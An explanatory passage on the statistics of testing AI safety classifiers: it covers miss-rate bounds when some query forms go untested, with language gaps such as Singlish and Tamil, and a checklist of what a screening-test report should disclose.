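These calculations apply only to the kinds of rewrite in the test. If the bank tests typos, paraphrases and Spanish, a clean result puts no upper limit on the miss rate for Singlish. WildGuard caught at least 65% of RabakBench's unsafe texts in Singlish and under 2% in Tamil, so results in one language can be almost useless for predicting results in another.

Suppose 5% of the bank's forbidden queries arrive in forms that it didn't test. If the upper limit on the miss rate for the tested forms is 1.6%, the overall miss rate could be as high as 0.95 × 1.6% + 5%, or 6.5%. Testing a million more rewrites in the same forms could not bring this overall limit below 5%. Testing a few dozen queries in the missing forms would help far more. A similar problem arises when queries in a tested language involve unfamiliar subjects or styles.

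No settled standard exists for reporting such tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by bodies from nine countries and the European Union, recommends stating what a test excludes and checking automatic scoring against human judgements. But it doesn't cover tests of safeguards or how to interpret results. A report on a screening test should disclose at least the following.

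- The classifier's version, the threshold, and the policy or a description of it.
- The number of seed prompts, rewrites per seed and repeated runs, as separate figures.
- The source of the seeds, the writers of the rewrites, and the share of rewrites that reviewers rejected.
- Counts of misses and wrongful blocks for each language and rewrite type, with the number of queries behind each count.
- The 95% limits, the method of clustering, and any assumed value of r.
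- Every comparison the testers made, with those they chose in advance marked.
- The scoring method and how often it disagreed with people.
- The languages, scripts and kinds of rewrite that the test left out.
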